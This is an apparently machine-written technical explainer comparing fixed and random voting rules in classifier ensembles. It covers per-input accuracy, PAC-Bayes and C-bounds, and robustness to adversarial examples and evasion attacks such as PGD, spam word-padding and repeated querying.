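# Random or fixed voting in classifier ensembles: accuracy on each input and resistance to adversarial attack

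## Ensembles, voting rules and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Many current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their parameters from labelled examples. An ensemble classifier runs several models, called its members, and combines their answers into one. Because members tend to make different mistakes, the combined answer is often more accurate than any single member's.

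An ensemble can combine its classifiers' votes by a fixed rule, which always gives the same input the same label, or by a random rule, which may give it different labels at different times. On ordinary inputs, the choice mostly affects accuracy and the amount of computation. It also affects security when attackers supply some of the inputs to get wrong answers, and many proposed defences rely on randomness to make their attacks harder.

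### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it while a person would label it as before. In the best-known image case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. People cannot see the change, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the original "panda" and the altered copy "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

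Such a small change works because it alters every pixel at once. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the *n* input values. If the attacker raises each value with a positive weight by ε and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε, the score rises by ε·*m*·*n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring sign. Although ε is tiny, a photograph has many thousands of values, so the small changes can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

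Spam is the older case. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested two filters that give each word a weight and block a message when the total passes a threshold. A spammer can lower the total by adding words typical of legitimate mail. Without access to the filter, adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam through. When the spammer could send test messages and see which were blocked, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. Newer filters are still vulnerable. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, attacked six deep-learning filters by changing characters, words and sentences, and they cite an earlier character-level attack that cut accuracy on one email collection from 99% to 40%.

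Real attackers often use cruder methods than researchers do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a commercial phishing-page detector that is an ensemble. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

An ensemble may not stop adversarial examples, because they transfer between models, and even models with different designs or training data often mislabel the same altered input. If one change fools every member, no way of combining their answers helps.

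### Five members and one image

In this example, five ensemble members each classify an image of a panda as either "panda" or "gibbon". Each member outputs a score between 0 and 1 for "panda" and returns that label if the score is above 0.5.

| Member | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "panda" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Label | panda | panda | panda | gibbon | gibbon |

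A *fixed vote* combines all members' answers using set weights and returns the same label for the same input. The plain majority vote is a fixed vote with equal weights and a threshold of one half. Here, three of the five members answer "panda", so it always returns "panda".

A fixed vote can also average the scores instead of counting labels. The average here is 0.46, so the answer is always "gibbon", because one very confident error outweighs three correct answers given with little confidence. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) saw this happen in practice in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*. They combined three networks, each hardened against attack by a different method, and tested them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Summing the members' raw scores left 51.9% of the images correctly labelled under attack, which is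 worse than the best member alone (54.9%), while counting labels left about 57%. On images built to fool the summed scores, two members were still right about two times in three, but the third was right only 48.8% of the time, and its errors pulled the sum towards wrong labels. The comparison is not perfectly even, since a count of labels has no gradient for an attack to follow and the researchers had to devise new attacks for it. Unless scores are mentioned, "fixed vote" means the count of labels.

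For each query, a *random draw* picks one member, with set probabilities that don't depend on the input, and returns that member's label. With equal probabilities, the panda image gets the right label 60% of the time. This rule is also called a "randomized ensemble" or "mixture". Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) stress in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that a majority vote cancels the minority's votes, whereas in a mixture every member keeps its share of influence whatever the others output.

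A *random committee* is a compromise between the two. It draws *k* members for each query and returns their majority label. Five members make ten possible committees of three, and seven of those contain at least two of A, B and C, so the panda image gets the right label 70% of the time. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that trains each member on a different subset of the input's features, draws about a third of the members for each query, and sums their scores. If committees of three summed their scores on the panda image, they would be right only 40% of the time, because E's score decides the result in the six committees that include E.

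*Noise added to the input* needs only one model. The rule adds random noise to the image and returns the model's label for the noisy copy. If member A labels 80 of every 100 noisy copies "panda", the rule is right 80% of the time. Pinot and colleagues point out that this amounts to drawing at random from an infinite collection of slightly different classifiers. Randomized smoothing uses the same noise but returns the most probable label over all noisy copies, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines it, which makes it close to a fixed vote.

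These percentages are examples of *per-input accuracy*, the probability, over the voting rule's own randomness, that the rule labels a given input correctly. For a fixed vote, this probability is either 0 or 1.

### Perturbation budget and adversarial risk

An attacker without limits could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon, and then "gibbon" would be correct. Researchers therefore give the attacker a *perturbation budget*, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A small norm serves as a proxy for a change too small to notice, because nobody can measure noticeability directly.

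For CIFAR images, Pinot and colleagues give typical budgets of 0.031 in the max norm, about eight of the 255 brightness steps, and 0.4 to 0.8 in the Euclidean norm. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and changing them all by 0.031 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.7, so a good result at one budget in one norm is little evidence of a good result at another. For spam, the natural budget is a count, such as the number of added words.

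*Adversarial risk* is the expected error when the attacker replaces each input by the worst one within the budget. For a deterministic classifier *h*, with input *x* and correct label *y*, it is

$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{h(x')\neq y\}\Big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if any allowed *x′* gets a wrong label and 0 otherwise, and the expectation averages over the data. For a randomized classifier *H*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, replace the yes-or-no error by its probability:

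$$R_\varepsilon(H)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\Pr\{H(x')\neq y\}\Big].$$

In the second formula, the attacker chooses one *x′* before the rule makes its draw, so that single altered input has to work against as much of the ensemble as possible.

Suppose the worst allowed change to the panda image makes C wrong as well and leaves A and B right. The fixed vote's loss on this image rises from 0 to 1, while the random draw's loss rises only from 0.4 to 0.6, so the random draw now has the lower loss. Which rule has the lower risk overall depends on how often each has the lower loss across the data, and by how much.

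The exact maximum is usually too hard to compute for large networks, so experimenters run an attack and report *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. A weak attack misses errors that a stronger one would find, so the reported robust accuracy is never lower than the true one on the same test inputs.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. It repeats one step:

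$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big).$$

Here *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel a distance α in that direction, and Π then brings the result back within the budget, which in the max norm means clipping each pixel's total change to between −ε and ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that other gradient methods would not do much better against a single network, but it is not evidence about ensembles.

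At each step of adversarial training, an attack such as PGD searches for a damaging version of each training example, and the update then lowers the loss on that version. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) notes that PGD can make an undefended network mislabel every image in a test set. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against PGD. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) still lists adversarial training and randomized smoothing as the two broad routes to robustness, but warns that adversarial training may not protect against new kinds of attack that were not used in training.

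### Three attackers

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the members in full, including their parameters and the probabilities with which the rule draws them, and can compute gradients and run PGD on a private copy. Few real attackers know this much, but, as NIST explains, assuming that they do tests a system against the worst case. An *adaptive attack* is one designed for the particular defence under test. Testing a defence only against off-the-shelf attacks is not a serious test.

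In a *query attack*, the attacker sees only the answers to the inputs they send. Some services return scores, from which the attacker can estimate a gradient. Others return only a label, so the attacker has to find the boundary between labels by trial and error. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The spammer who needed 30 words instead of 150 used queries this way. Random answers can disrupt such a search, because two queries on either side of the boundary no longer reliably get different labels. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues count how many queries an evasion takes, reasoning that each one uses some of the attacker's resources or risks detection.

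*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes *repeated submission*, in which an attacker sends the same input until one answer is wrong. This requires no skill, and it makes sense wherever queries are easy to make and one success is enough. Repetition gains nothing against a fixed vote, but a random draw misclassifies the panda image about two times in five, even if the attacker does not alter it. The weakness comes from *fresh randomness*, a new draw for every query. An operator can remove it by reusing one draw for all queries (a *fixed seed*), but this also removes the unpredictability. Adversarial risk does not capture this attack because it measures the average error per query, not the chance of at least one error in many queries. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the case out of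 their analysis.

None of the three attackers can predict or control the next draw. Dbouk and Shanbhag define the rule so that the choice of member is independent of the input, which means an attacker cannot influence the choice by changing the input. Even the white-box attacker knows only the probabilities for the draw. Whether a real system meets this condition depends on ordinary computer security. NIST lists the random number generator among the components that an attacker with control of the source code might modify, and an attacker who did so would know which member would answer each query.

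### Whether to randomize

Published advice conflicts on whether to draw one member of a trained ensemble at random or count the labels from all of them. Pinot and colleagues prove that a randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one when the attacker incurs a small penalty for making changes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, with two classes, every randomized classifier has a deterministic counterpart that does at least as well. Lucas and colleagues find that the robustness of the randomized defences they examined comes mostly from parts of the design other than randomization.

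Experiments can also make the effect of randomness harder to isolate by changing several things at once. In a test by Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues on 600 synthetic data points, a query attack succeeded every time against a single classifier, 32.5% of the time against the random committee, and 35.6% of the time against the committee with random selection switched off. Nearly all of the improvement remained without the randomness, and the three-point gap may be noise because the data set is so small.

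Each rule's accuracy on a single input comes first, because adversarial risk is an average of such quantities. The theory comes next, with two classes before three or more, because the strongest result against randomness covers only two. The theory identifies which ensemble members would make randomness worthwhile but not how to build them, so construction methods follow, and then tests against each of the three attackers. An operator needs those results to choose between random and fixed answers for a system in use.

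## Computing the accuracy of each rule on a single input

With two classes, each rule's accuracy on an input depends only on *p*, the total weight of the members that label the input correctly. For the panda image, *p* is 0.6 because three of the five equally weighted members label it "panda".

A fixed vote with a threshold of one half is right with probability 1 if *p* is above one half and with probability 0 if it is below. An exact tie needs a convention, and Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, count it as an error. A random draw is right with probability *p*. A random committee with an odd number *k* of members is right when more than half of them are, which has probability

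$$A_k(p)=\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{k-j}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *j* of the *k* draws pick correct members. For *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.6, the sum is 3 × 0.36 × 0.4 + 0.216 = 0.648.

| Rule | Accuracy if *p* = 0.6 | Accuracy if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw (*k* = 1) | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Committee of 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| Committee of 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
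| Committee of 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 |
| Committee of 101 | about 0.98 | about 0.02 |
| Fixed vote | 1 | 0 |

The formula assumes that a committee can include the same member more than once. This hardly affects the accuracy for an ensemble of hundreds, but it matters for one with five members. If the members must be different, committees of three label the panda image correctly 70% of the time instead of 64.8%, and a committee of five gives the same result as the fixed vote.

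Switching from the vote to the draw lowers accuracy on an input by 1 − *p* if the majority is right and raises it by *p* if the majority is wrong. In both cases the change equals the weight of the minority, so it is largest where the members are most evenly split. A committee shifts accuracy in the same directions, but by less. All this assumes that both rules use the same weights. If an operator votes with one set of weights and draws with another, *p* has two values and the comparisons below do not apply.

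### More than two classes

With more than two classes, a fixed vote usually returns the label with the largest total weight (plurality voting), so the right label no longer needs a majority. If the right label has 40% of the weight and two wrong labels have 30% each, the vote is right although *p* is only 0.4. With *K* classes, the vote is always right when *p* exceeds 1/2 and always wrong when *p* is below 1/*K*. Between these limits, the result depends on how the remaining weight is spread over the wrong labels. Errors do little harm when they are scattered over many labels, but as much harm as in a two-class problem when they all fall on one.

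The random draw is right with probability *p* no matter how the errors are spread across the wrong classes. A committee gets some of the benefit that plurality voting gets when the errors are split. In the example with shares of 40, 30 and 30%, a committee of three that breaks ties at random is right 42.4% of the time, compared with 35.2% for two classes and the same *p*.

Cornelio, Donini and colleagues (2019), in *Voting with Random Classifiers (VORACE)*, measured the gain from plurality voting on 22 public datasets with two to eleven classes. Their ensembles combined decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines with randomly chosen settings. In ensembles of 50, the average member had an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.863, the best member 0.866 and the plurality vote 0.907. A random draw from the same ensemble would score roughly as well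 as the average member, or about 0.04 below the vote on these datasets. A vote of only five members achieved most of the gain from voting, scoring 0.889.

### How often two queries disagree

Under a random draw with fresh randomness, two queries with the same input get different labels when one draw lands on a correct member and the other on a wrong one. With two classes, the probability of this is

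$$2p(1-p).$$

Two independent random draws of a classifier disagree on the panda image with probability 0.48, close to the two-class maximum of 0.5 at an even split. With more classes, the probability of disagreement is one minus the sum of the squared label shares. For a committee, *A*ₖ(*p*) replaces *p*, so at *p* = 0.6 two committees of 11 disagree 37% of the time and two committees of 101 about 4% of the time.

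The formula gives the same value for *p* and 1 − *p*, so consistent answers are not evidence of correct answers. At *p* = 0.05, two queries agree about 90% of the time, and when they agree, the label is nearly always wrong.

Real models can disagree surprisingly often on the same input. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 random forests (each itself an ensemble of decision trees) on resampled versions of COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. For about half the people in the test set, two forests picked at random agreed less than 70% of the time, which means that at most about 82% of the forests made the same prediction. For nearly a quarter, two forests agreed only about half the time, so deploying one of the forests at random would decide their cases almost by chance.

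Cooper and colleagues estimate the chance of agreement from counts. If *B*₁ of *B* models give one label and *B*₀ give the other, the estimate is

$$1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

This estimate compares pairs of different models and treats them as a sample from all the models the training process could have produced. For the panda image, it gives a disagreement rate of 0.6. The formula 2*p*(1 − *p*) gives 0.48 because two random draws from a fixed set of five can pick the same member twice. That formula is the right one when the ensemble consists of exactly those five members.

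### From one input to a dataset

A rule's accuracy on a dataset is the average of its accuracies on the individual inputs. Two examples, each with three equally weighted members and two classes, show that either rule can be more accurate.

In the first case, exactly one member errs on each input, though not always the same one. Then *p* is 2/3 for every input, so the draw errs a third of the time and the vote never errs.

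In the second case, two members err on a fraction *q* of the inputs and no member errs anywhere else. The draw errs on 2*q*/3 of the inputs and the vote on *q*. If *q* is 0.3, the draw has an error of 20% and the vote 30%. The vote is less accurate because the errors coincide, so the two wrong members outvote the one that is right.

There is a limit to how badly a vote can lose to a draw. Let *w* = 1 − *p* be the weight of the members that err on an input. If the vote is wrong, *w* is at least 1/2, so the vote's error of 1 is at most 2*w*. If the vote is right, its error of 0 is also at most 2*w*. The draw's error on the input is *w*, so averaging over the data gives

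$$\text{error of the vote}\;\le\;2\times\text{error of the draw}.$$

Germain and colleagues prove the bound input by input in this way for two classes. It also holds for plurality voting, because a plurality vote can go wrong only where at least half the weight errs, as Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) note in *When are ensembles really effective?*

The vote's error rate can be arbitrarily close to twice the draw's. If 51 of 101 members make the same error on a fraction *q* of the inputs and no member errs elsewhere, the vote errs 1.98 times as often as the draw. No fixed multiple of the vote's error rate limits the draw's. With two classes, the draw can err on almost half of the inputs while the vote is always right. With ten classes, the draw can err on almost 90% of them while the vote is always right, if the right label is always just ahead of nine equally popular wrong ones.

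In practice the vote usually wins. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) describes the factor of two as a worst case and notes that real votes typically do better than the draw. Theisen and colleagues give a condition, which they call competence, under which a vote is never worse. For every *t* between 0 and 1/2, it requires

$$\Pr\big(t\le w<\tfrac12\big)\;\ge\;\Pr\big(\tfrac12\le w\le 1-t\big).$$

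With two classes, the left side is the share of inputs on which the draw is less accurate than the vote by at least *t*, and the right side is the share on which it is more accurate by at least *t*. If the left side is at least as large as the right for every *t*, the draw cannot be more accurate than the vote overall.

The second three-member case fails this test at *t* = 1/3, where the left side is 0 and the right side is *q*. It would pass the looser description in *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024), that more members are right than wrong on most inputs, so checking an ensemble requires the full inequality. Theisen and colleagues tested the full inequality on held-out image, text, chemical and medical data, and nearly all of their ensembles passed. The exceptions were ensembles of the language model BERT on two text tasks, where the violations were small and may have been noise.

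Theisen and colleagues also prove that the random draw's error exceeds the vote's by no more than the average disagreement rate between two members. This gives an easily measured upper limit on the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs by drawing at random. Among their ensembles, networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly often had a lower disagreement rate than error rate, and voting was only slightly more accurate than the average member. Random forests gained much more from voting, so they lose more from a random draw.

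### What PAC-Bayes theory and the C-bound add

The factor-of-two bound relates true error rates, but an operator has only errors measured on a sample. PAC-Bayes theory closes that gap ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Its literature uses the name "Gibbs classifier" for the random draw. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, give a standard version of the result. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of *n* examples,

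$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R\,\|\,R\big)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\Big].$$

Here *R̂* is the draw's measured error and *R* is its true error. The function kl(*a*‖*b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)) measures the gap between two error rates. KL(ρ‖π) measures how far the weights in use, ρ, are from π, the weights fixed before seeing the examples.

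Suppose five equally weighted members have an average error of 10% on 10,000 fresh examples. With δ = 0.05 and the weights left equal, the right-hand side is 0.00083, and the true error of a random draw is at most about 11.3%. The factor of two then guarantees only that the vote's error is at most 22.5%. The inequality holds for all weights at once, so an operator may tune the weights on the same examples. Moving from equal weights to all the weight on one member adds only ln 5, about 1.6, inside the bracket.

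Tuning weights to minimise this guarantee is usually a mistake if the system will vote. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* reports that doing so typically increased the test error. The draw's error is a weighted average of the members' errors, so minimising it favours putting most of the weight on the best member, which loses the benefit of voting.

A better bound has to take account of whether errors coincide. For two classes, *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests* (2018) splits the draw's error into two parts: the joint error, which is the probability that two independently drawn members are both wrong, plus half the disagreement rate *d*. For a given error of the draw, more disagreement therefore means fewer shared errors. The C-bound, which Germain and colleagues develop at length, uses this. If the draw's error *R* is below one half,

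$$\text{error of the vote}\;\le\;1-\frac{(1-2R)^2}{1-2d}.$$

It comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance of the winning margin across inputs as well as its average. A simpler alternative, the second-order bound, is four times the joint error. The two three-member cases, with *q* = 0.3 in the second, show how much the choice of bound matters:

| | One member errs on every input | Two err together on 30% of inputs |
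|---|---|---|
| Error of the draw | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Disagreement rate | 0.444 | 0.133 |
| Factor-of-two bound on the vote | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| Second-order bound | 0.444 | 0.533 |
| C-bound | 0 | 0.509 |
| Actual error of the vote | 0 | 0.300 |

The C-bound is exact in the first case and looser than the factor-of-two bound in the second. Germain and colleagues prove that the C-bound is the tighter of the two whenever disagreement exceeds the draw's error. Bastian and colleagues show that the second-order bound falls between the other two under that condition, as in the first case, and is the loosest of the three when disagreement is lower, as in the second. According to *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound* (2021), the joint error is at least the draw's error divided by the number of members, and the first case reaches this minimum. With identical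 members, the second-order bound is twice as large as the factor-of-two bound.

Germain and colleagues also compared the C-bound with the error of real votes, using ensembles of very simple classifiers trained with AdaBoost, a method that adds members one at a time. For each dataset, they recorded 20 votes of growing size. The vote's error rose almost linearly with the C-bound but had no clear relation to the draw's error alone. An operator can estimate the disagreement term in the C-bound from unlabelled inputs, because disagreement does not depend on the correct labels.

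Random committees also appear in this theory, where the "binomial bound" that Bastian and colleagues describe is twice the error of a committee of *N*. As *N* grows, the committee behaves more like the vote, but the penalty for working from a sample grows in proportion to *N*, so large committees give weak guarantees. Bastian and colleagues avoid committees by drawing a complete set of voting weights once, keeping it, and bounding the error of that vote. Their guarantees were much tighter than those from the older bounds. They wanted a fixed answer for practical reasons, for example so that a patient would get the same diagnosis twice.

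### Condorcet's theorem and independent errors

The standard argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns majority votes between two options (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*). If every voter is right with the same probability above one half, and the voters err independently, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

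The numbers in the first table also apply to a fixed vote, where 0.6 is each member's accuracy over the whole dataset and *k* is the number of members. If 101 members are each right on 60% of the inputs and err independently, their vote is right on about 98% of the inputs, while a member drawn at random for each input is right on 60%.

The two uses of the formula rely on different kinds of independence. The voting rule makes a random committee's draws independent, so a large committee's answer approaches the full vote's answer on that input, right or wrong. Condorcet's theorem needs independence across inputs, which means that when one member errs, the others must be no more likely than usual to err on the same input. This independence depends on how the members were built, and no voting rule can supply it.

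The members' average accuracy alone determines very little about the accuracy of their majority vote. Suppose each of 101 members is right on 60% of the inputs. If they all make identical errors, the vote is also right on 60%. If at most 50 of them ever err on the same input, the vote is always right. If their errors always come in groups of exactly 51, the vote is wrong on 79% of the inputs.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that human voters notoriously violate the independence assumption. They use weaker assumptions to prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. The same is true of classifier ensembles. If fifty members each had 86% accuracy and made independent errors, their majority vote would be wrong on fewer than one input in a million, but the 50-member ensembles of Cornelio and colleagues scored 0.907. Members trained on the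 same data tend to misclassify the same inputs.

Voting can still help when members are only partly independent. Germain and colleagues show that if *n* equally weighted members have pairwise uncorrelated errors, the vote's error is at most 1/(*n*(1 − 2*R*)²), where *R* is the error of a random draw. For 101 members with 40% error each, this guarantees an error below 25%, compared with 2% under full independence and 40% for a random draw.

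### Without an attacker, randomness can tie but not win

The second three-member case, in which the draw beat the vote, shows a weakness of that particular vote rather than a benefit of randomness on ordinary inputs. The draw's error is the weighted average of the members' errors, so at least one member alone does no worse than the draw. If the same two members always err together, the third never errs, and the best rule is to use only the third.

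Erdélyi, Erdélyi and Estivill-Castro (2021), in *Randomized Classifiers vs Human Decision-Makers*, give an example in which a random rule is as good as any other. Each input is a single number *x*, and the two classes are equally common. The first class is uniform on the interval from 0 to *b*, and the second is uniform on the interval from *a* to *a* + *b*. If *a* is smaller than *b*, the classes overlap between *a* and *b*, and an input there is equally likely to belong to either class.

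If *a* = 4 and *b* = 10, the second class runs from 4 to 14. One optimal fixed rule assigns inputs below 7, the midpoint of the overlap, to the first class and inputs above 7 to the second. It mislabels the 30% of the first class that lies above 7 and the 30% of the second class that lies below 7, so its total error is 30%. The random rule always picks the correct class outside the overlap and picks each class with probability 1/2 inside it. The overlap holds 60% of the inputs, and the rule mislabels half of them on average, so its total error is also 30%. In general, both rules have an error of (*b* − *a*)/(2*b*).

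The random rule cannot do better than tie. Suppose that at some *x* the first class has probability η, and a rule answers "first class" with probability *s*. The rule's accuracy there is

$$s\,\eta+(1-s)(1-\eta)\;\le\;\max(\eta,\,1-\eta),$$

because a weighted average never exceeds the larger of its two terms. The right-hand side is the accuracy of always giving the likelier label. A rule that really randomizes reaches it only where η is exactly one half. Erdélyi and colleagues conclude that a randomized classifier can be optimal, which is correct, but their example gives no accuracy-based reason to prefer one.

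Randomizing changes which inputs are misclassified. The fixed rule misclassifies every first-class input between 7 and 10 every time, whereas the random rule misclassifies each input in the overlap half the time. The argument that the two rules have equal error no longer holds when an attacker can alter the inputs, because the same altered input may not fool every member. A random rule can then have a strictly lower error.

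### Estimating *p* from logged answers

Given a log of every member's answer to an input and the correct label, *p* can be computed without statistical estimation by adding the weights of the members that were right. Theisen and colleagues do this for each input, with equal weights, to check competence. Without the correct label, the log still gives each label's share of the weight and the disagreement rate, but not which share is *p*.

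Sampling error enters when the log holds only the answers that users received, each from one random draw, or when the collection of classifiers is too large to run in full, as with noise added to the input. If *c* of *m* independent draws were right, the estimate of *p* is *c*/*m*, and its standard error follows from the binomial distribution:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

In practice, *c*/*m* replaces *p* under the root. With 60 right answers in 100 draws, the standard error is 0.049 and a 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.70, so even 100 draws are barely enough to tell which way the fixed vote would go. The number of draws needed to distinguish *p* from one half at the 95% level grows as *p* approaches one half, from roughly 90 when *p* is 0.6 to 380 when it is 0.55 and 9,600 when it is 0.51.

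The formula fails when all the logged answers agree, because it gives a standard error of zero. After 100 right answers out of 100, members with up to about 3% of the weight could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. At 3%, an attacker who can send the same input thousands of times would get many wrong answers.

An unbiased estimate of the disagreement rate is 2*c*(*m* − *c*)/(*m*(*m* − 1)). Substituting *c*/*m* for *p* in 2*p*(1 − *p*) gives a value that is slightly too low on average.

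Estimating the vote's average error over a dataset takes more logged answers per input than estimating the draw's. One logged answer per input gives an unbiased estimate of the draw's error, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points for 10,000 independent inputs and an error of 20%. The vote's error is harder to recover from such a log, because the majority of *m* logged draws is the answer of a random committee of *m*. With 11 logged answers per input, about a quarter of the inputs with *p* = 0.6 would appear to have *p* below one half. Running every member once on each test input avoids this problem.

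## Deciding whether randomness can help with two classes

On ordinary inputs, a random rule can at best match the best fixed rule. Under attack with two classes, a random draw from an ensemble can be more robust than every member, but some fixed vote of those members is at least as robust as the draw if the vote may use a threshold other than one half.

### Why a predictable choice can be exploited

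In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails and reveal their choices at the same time. The attacker wins if the choices match, and the defender wins if they differ. A defender who always plays heads loses every round once the attacker notices. Tossing a coin to choose lets the defender win half the time, whatever the attacker does. Any bias helps the attacker. If the defender plays heads 60% of the time, an attacker who always plays heads wins 60% of the rounds.

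Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe the same situation for two classifiers that both label an image correctly. An attacker can fool either classifier with a change within the perturbation budget, but no such change fools both. The attacker can therefore fool a system that always uses the same classifier every time, but can fool one that draws between the two with equal probability only half the time, because the attacker has to choose a change before the draw.

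Randomness has a similar advantage in forecasting. In each round, *n* experts predict yes or no, a forecaster uses their predictions to make its own, and then the true outcome appears. The weighted majority algorithm starts every expert with a weight of 1 and predicts the answer whose experts have more total weight. After each round, it multiplies each wrong expert's weight by 1 − η, where the learning rate η is at most one half. The randomized version updates the weights the same way but follows one expert, drawn with probability proportional to weight.

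The number of mistakes follows from comparing the total weight with the weight of the best expert. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total shrinks to at most 1 − η/2 of what it was. After *M* mistakes, it is at most *n*(1 − η/2)ᴹ. An expert with *m* mistakes still has a weight of (1 − η)ᵐ, which cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms and simplifying gives

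$$M\;\le\;2(1+\eta)\,m+\frac{2\ln n}{\eta}.$$

In the randomized version, if the wrong experts hold a fraction *F* of the weight, the probability of a mistake is *F* and the total shrinks to 1 − η*F* of what it was. The same comparison then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[M]\;\le\;(1+\eta)\,m+\frac{\ln n}{\eta}.$$

With 10 experts, the best of whom makes 20 mistakes, both bounds are lowest at a learning rate of about 0.34. The vote then makes at most about 67 mistakes, and the randomized version at most about 34 on average. The bounds differ by a factor of two because, when barely half of the weight is on wrong experts, the vote is certain to be wrong while the randomized version is wrong only about half the time.

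No deterministic method avoids this. Suppose one expert always says yes, another always says no, and an opponent who knows the forecaster's method always picks the outcome the forecaster does not predict. After 40 rounds, the forecaster has made 40 mistakes, while the better expert has made at most 20. The bound for the randomized version is about 27 here, if the opponent must pick each outcome before the random draw.

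The forecaster's opponent is more powerful than someone attacking a classifier, because the opponent decides the correct answer. An attacker can only alter the input, and the correct label for an altered image of a panda is still "panda". With two classes, this restriction allows a well-chosen fixed vote to do as well as a random draw.

### The game between classifier and attacker

Game theory models an adversarial attack as a game in which the classifier's operator picks a classifier to lower the error and the attacker picks a change to each input to raise it. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The equilibrium is pure if neither player randomizes and mixed if they may. Three papers reach seemingly conflicting conclusions about these equilibria.

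Pinot and colleagues begin with a pure equilibrium that they regard as an artefact. Take two classes with bell-shaped distributions on a line, with the decision boundary halfway between them. The attacker moves every input towards the boundary by the full budget. Both curves shift inwards by the same amount, so the best boundary stays where it was and neither player can improve. The attack achieves nothing on inputs that are too far from the boundary to cross it, or on inputs that the classifier already gets wrong.

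To rule this out, Pinot and colleagues give the attacker 1 point for each error and subtract a penalty λ for each altered input. The penalty is between 0 and 1 and stands for limited computing power or the risk of detection. (They also study a penalty that grows with the size of the change.) The attacker now alters only the inputs close enough to the boundary to cross it. This leaves a strip on the "yes" side that contains some "no" inputs but no "yes" inputs. The classifier's best response is to label that strip "no", but then the original attack is no longer the best one. They prove that one side can always do better by changing its strategy, so there is no pure equilibrium.

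They also prove that mixing any deterministic classifier *h*₁ with *h*₂, the best reply to the attack on *h*₁, lowers the score that the attacker can reach, provided the weight α on *h*₁ is below 1 but above both λ and 1 − λ. Adding *h*₂ exposes some inputs that *h*₁ handled safely, but an attack that fools only *h*₂ gains 1 − α on average. Because α is above 1 − λ, this gain is smaller than the attack penalty λ, so the attacker leaves those inputs alone. Where the attack on *h*₁ still works, the attacker's score falls from 1 − λ to α − λ.

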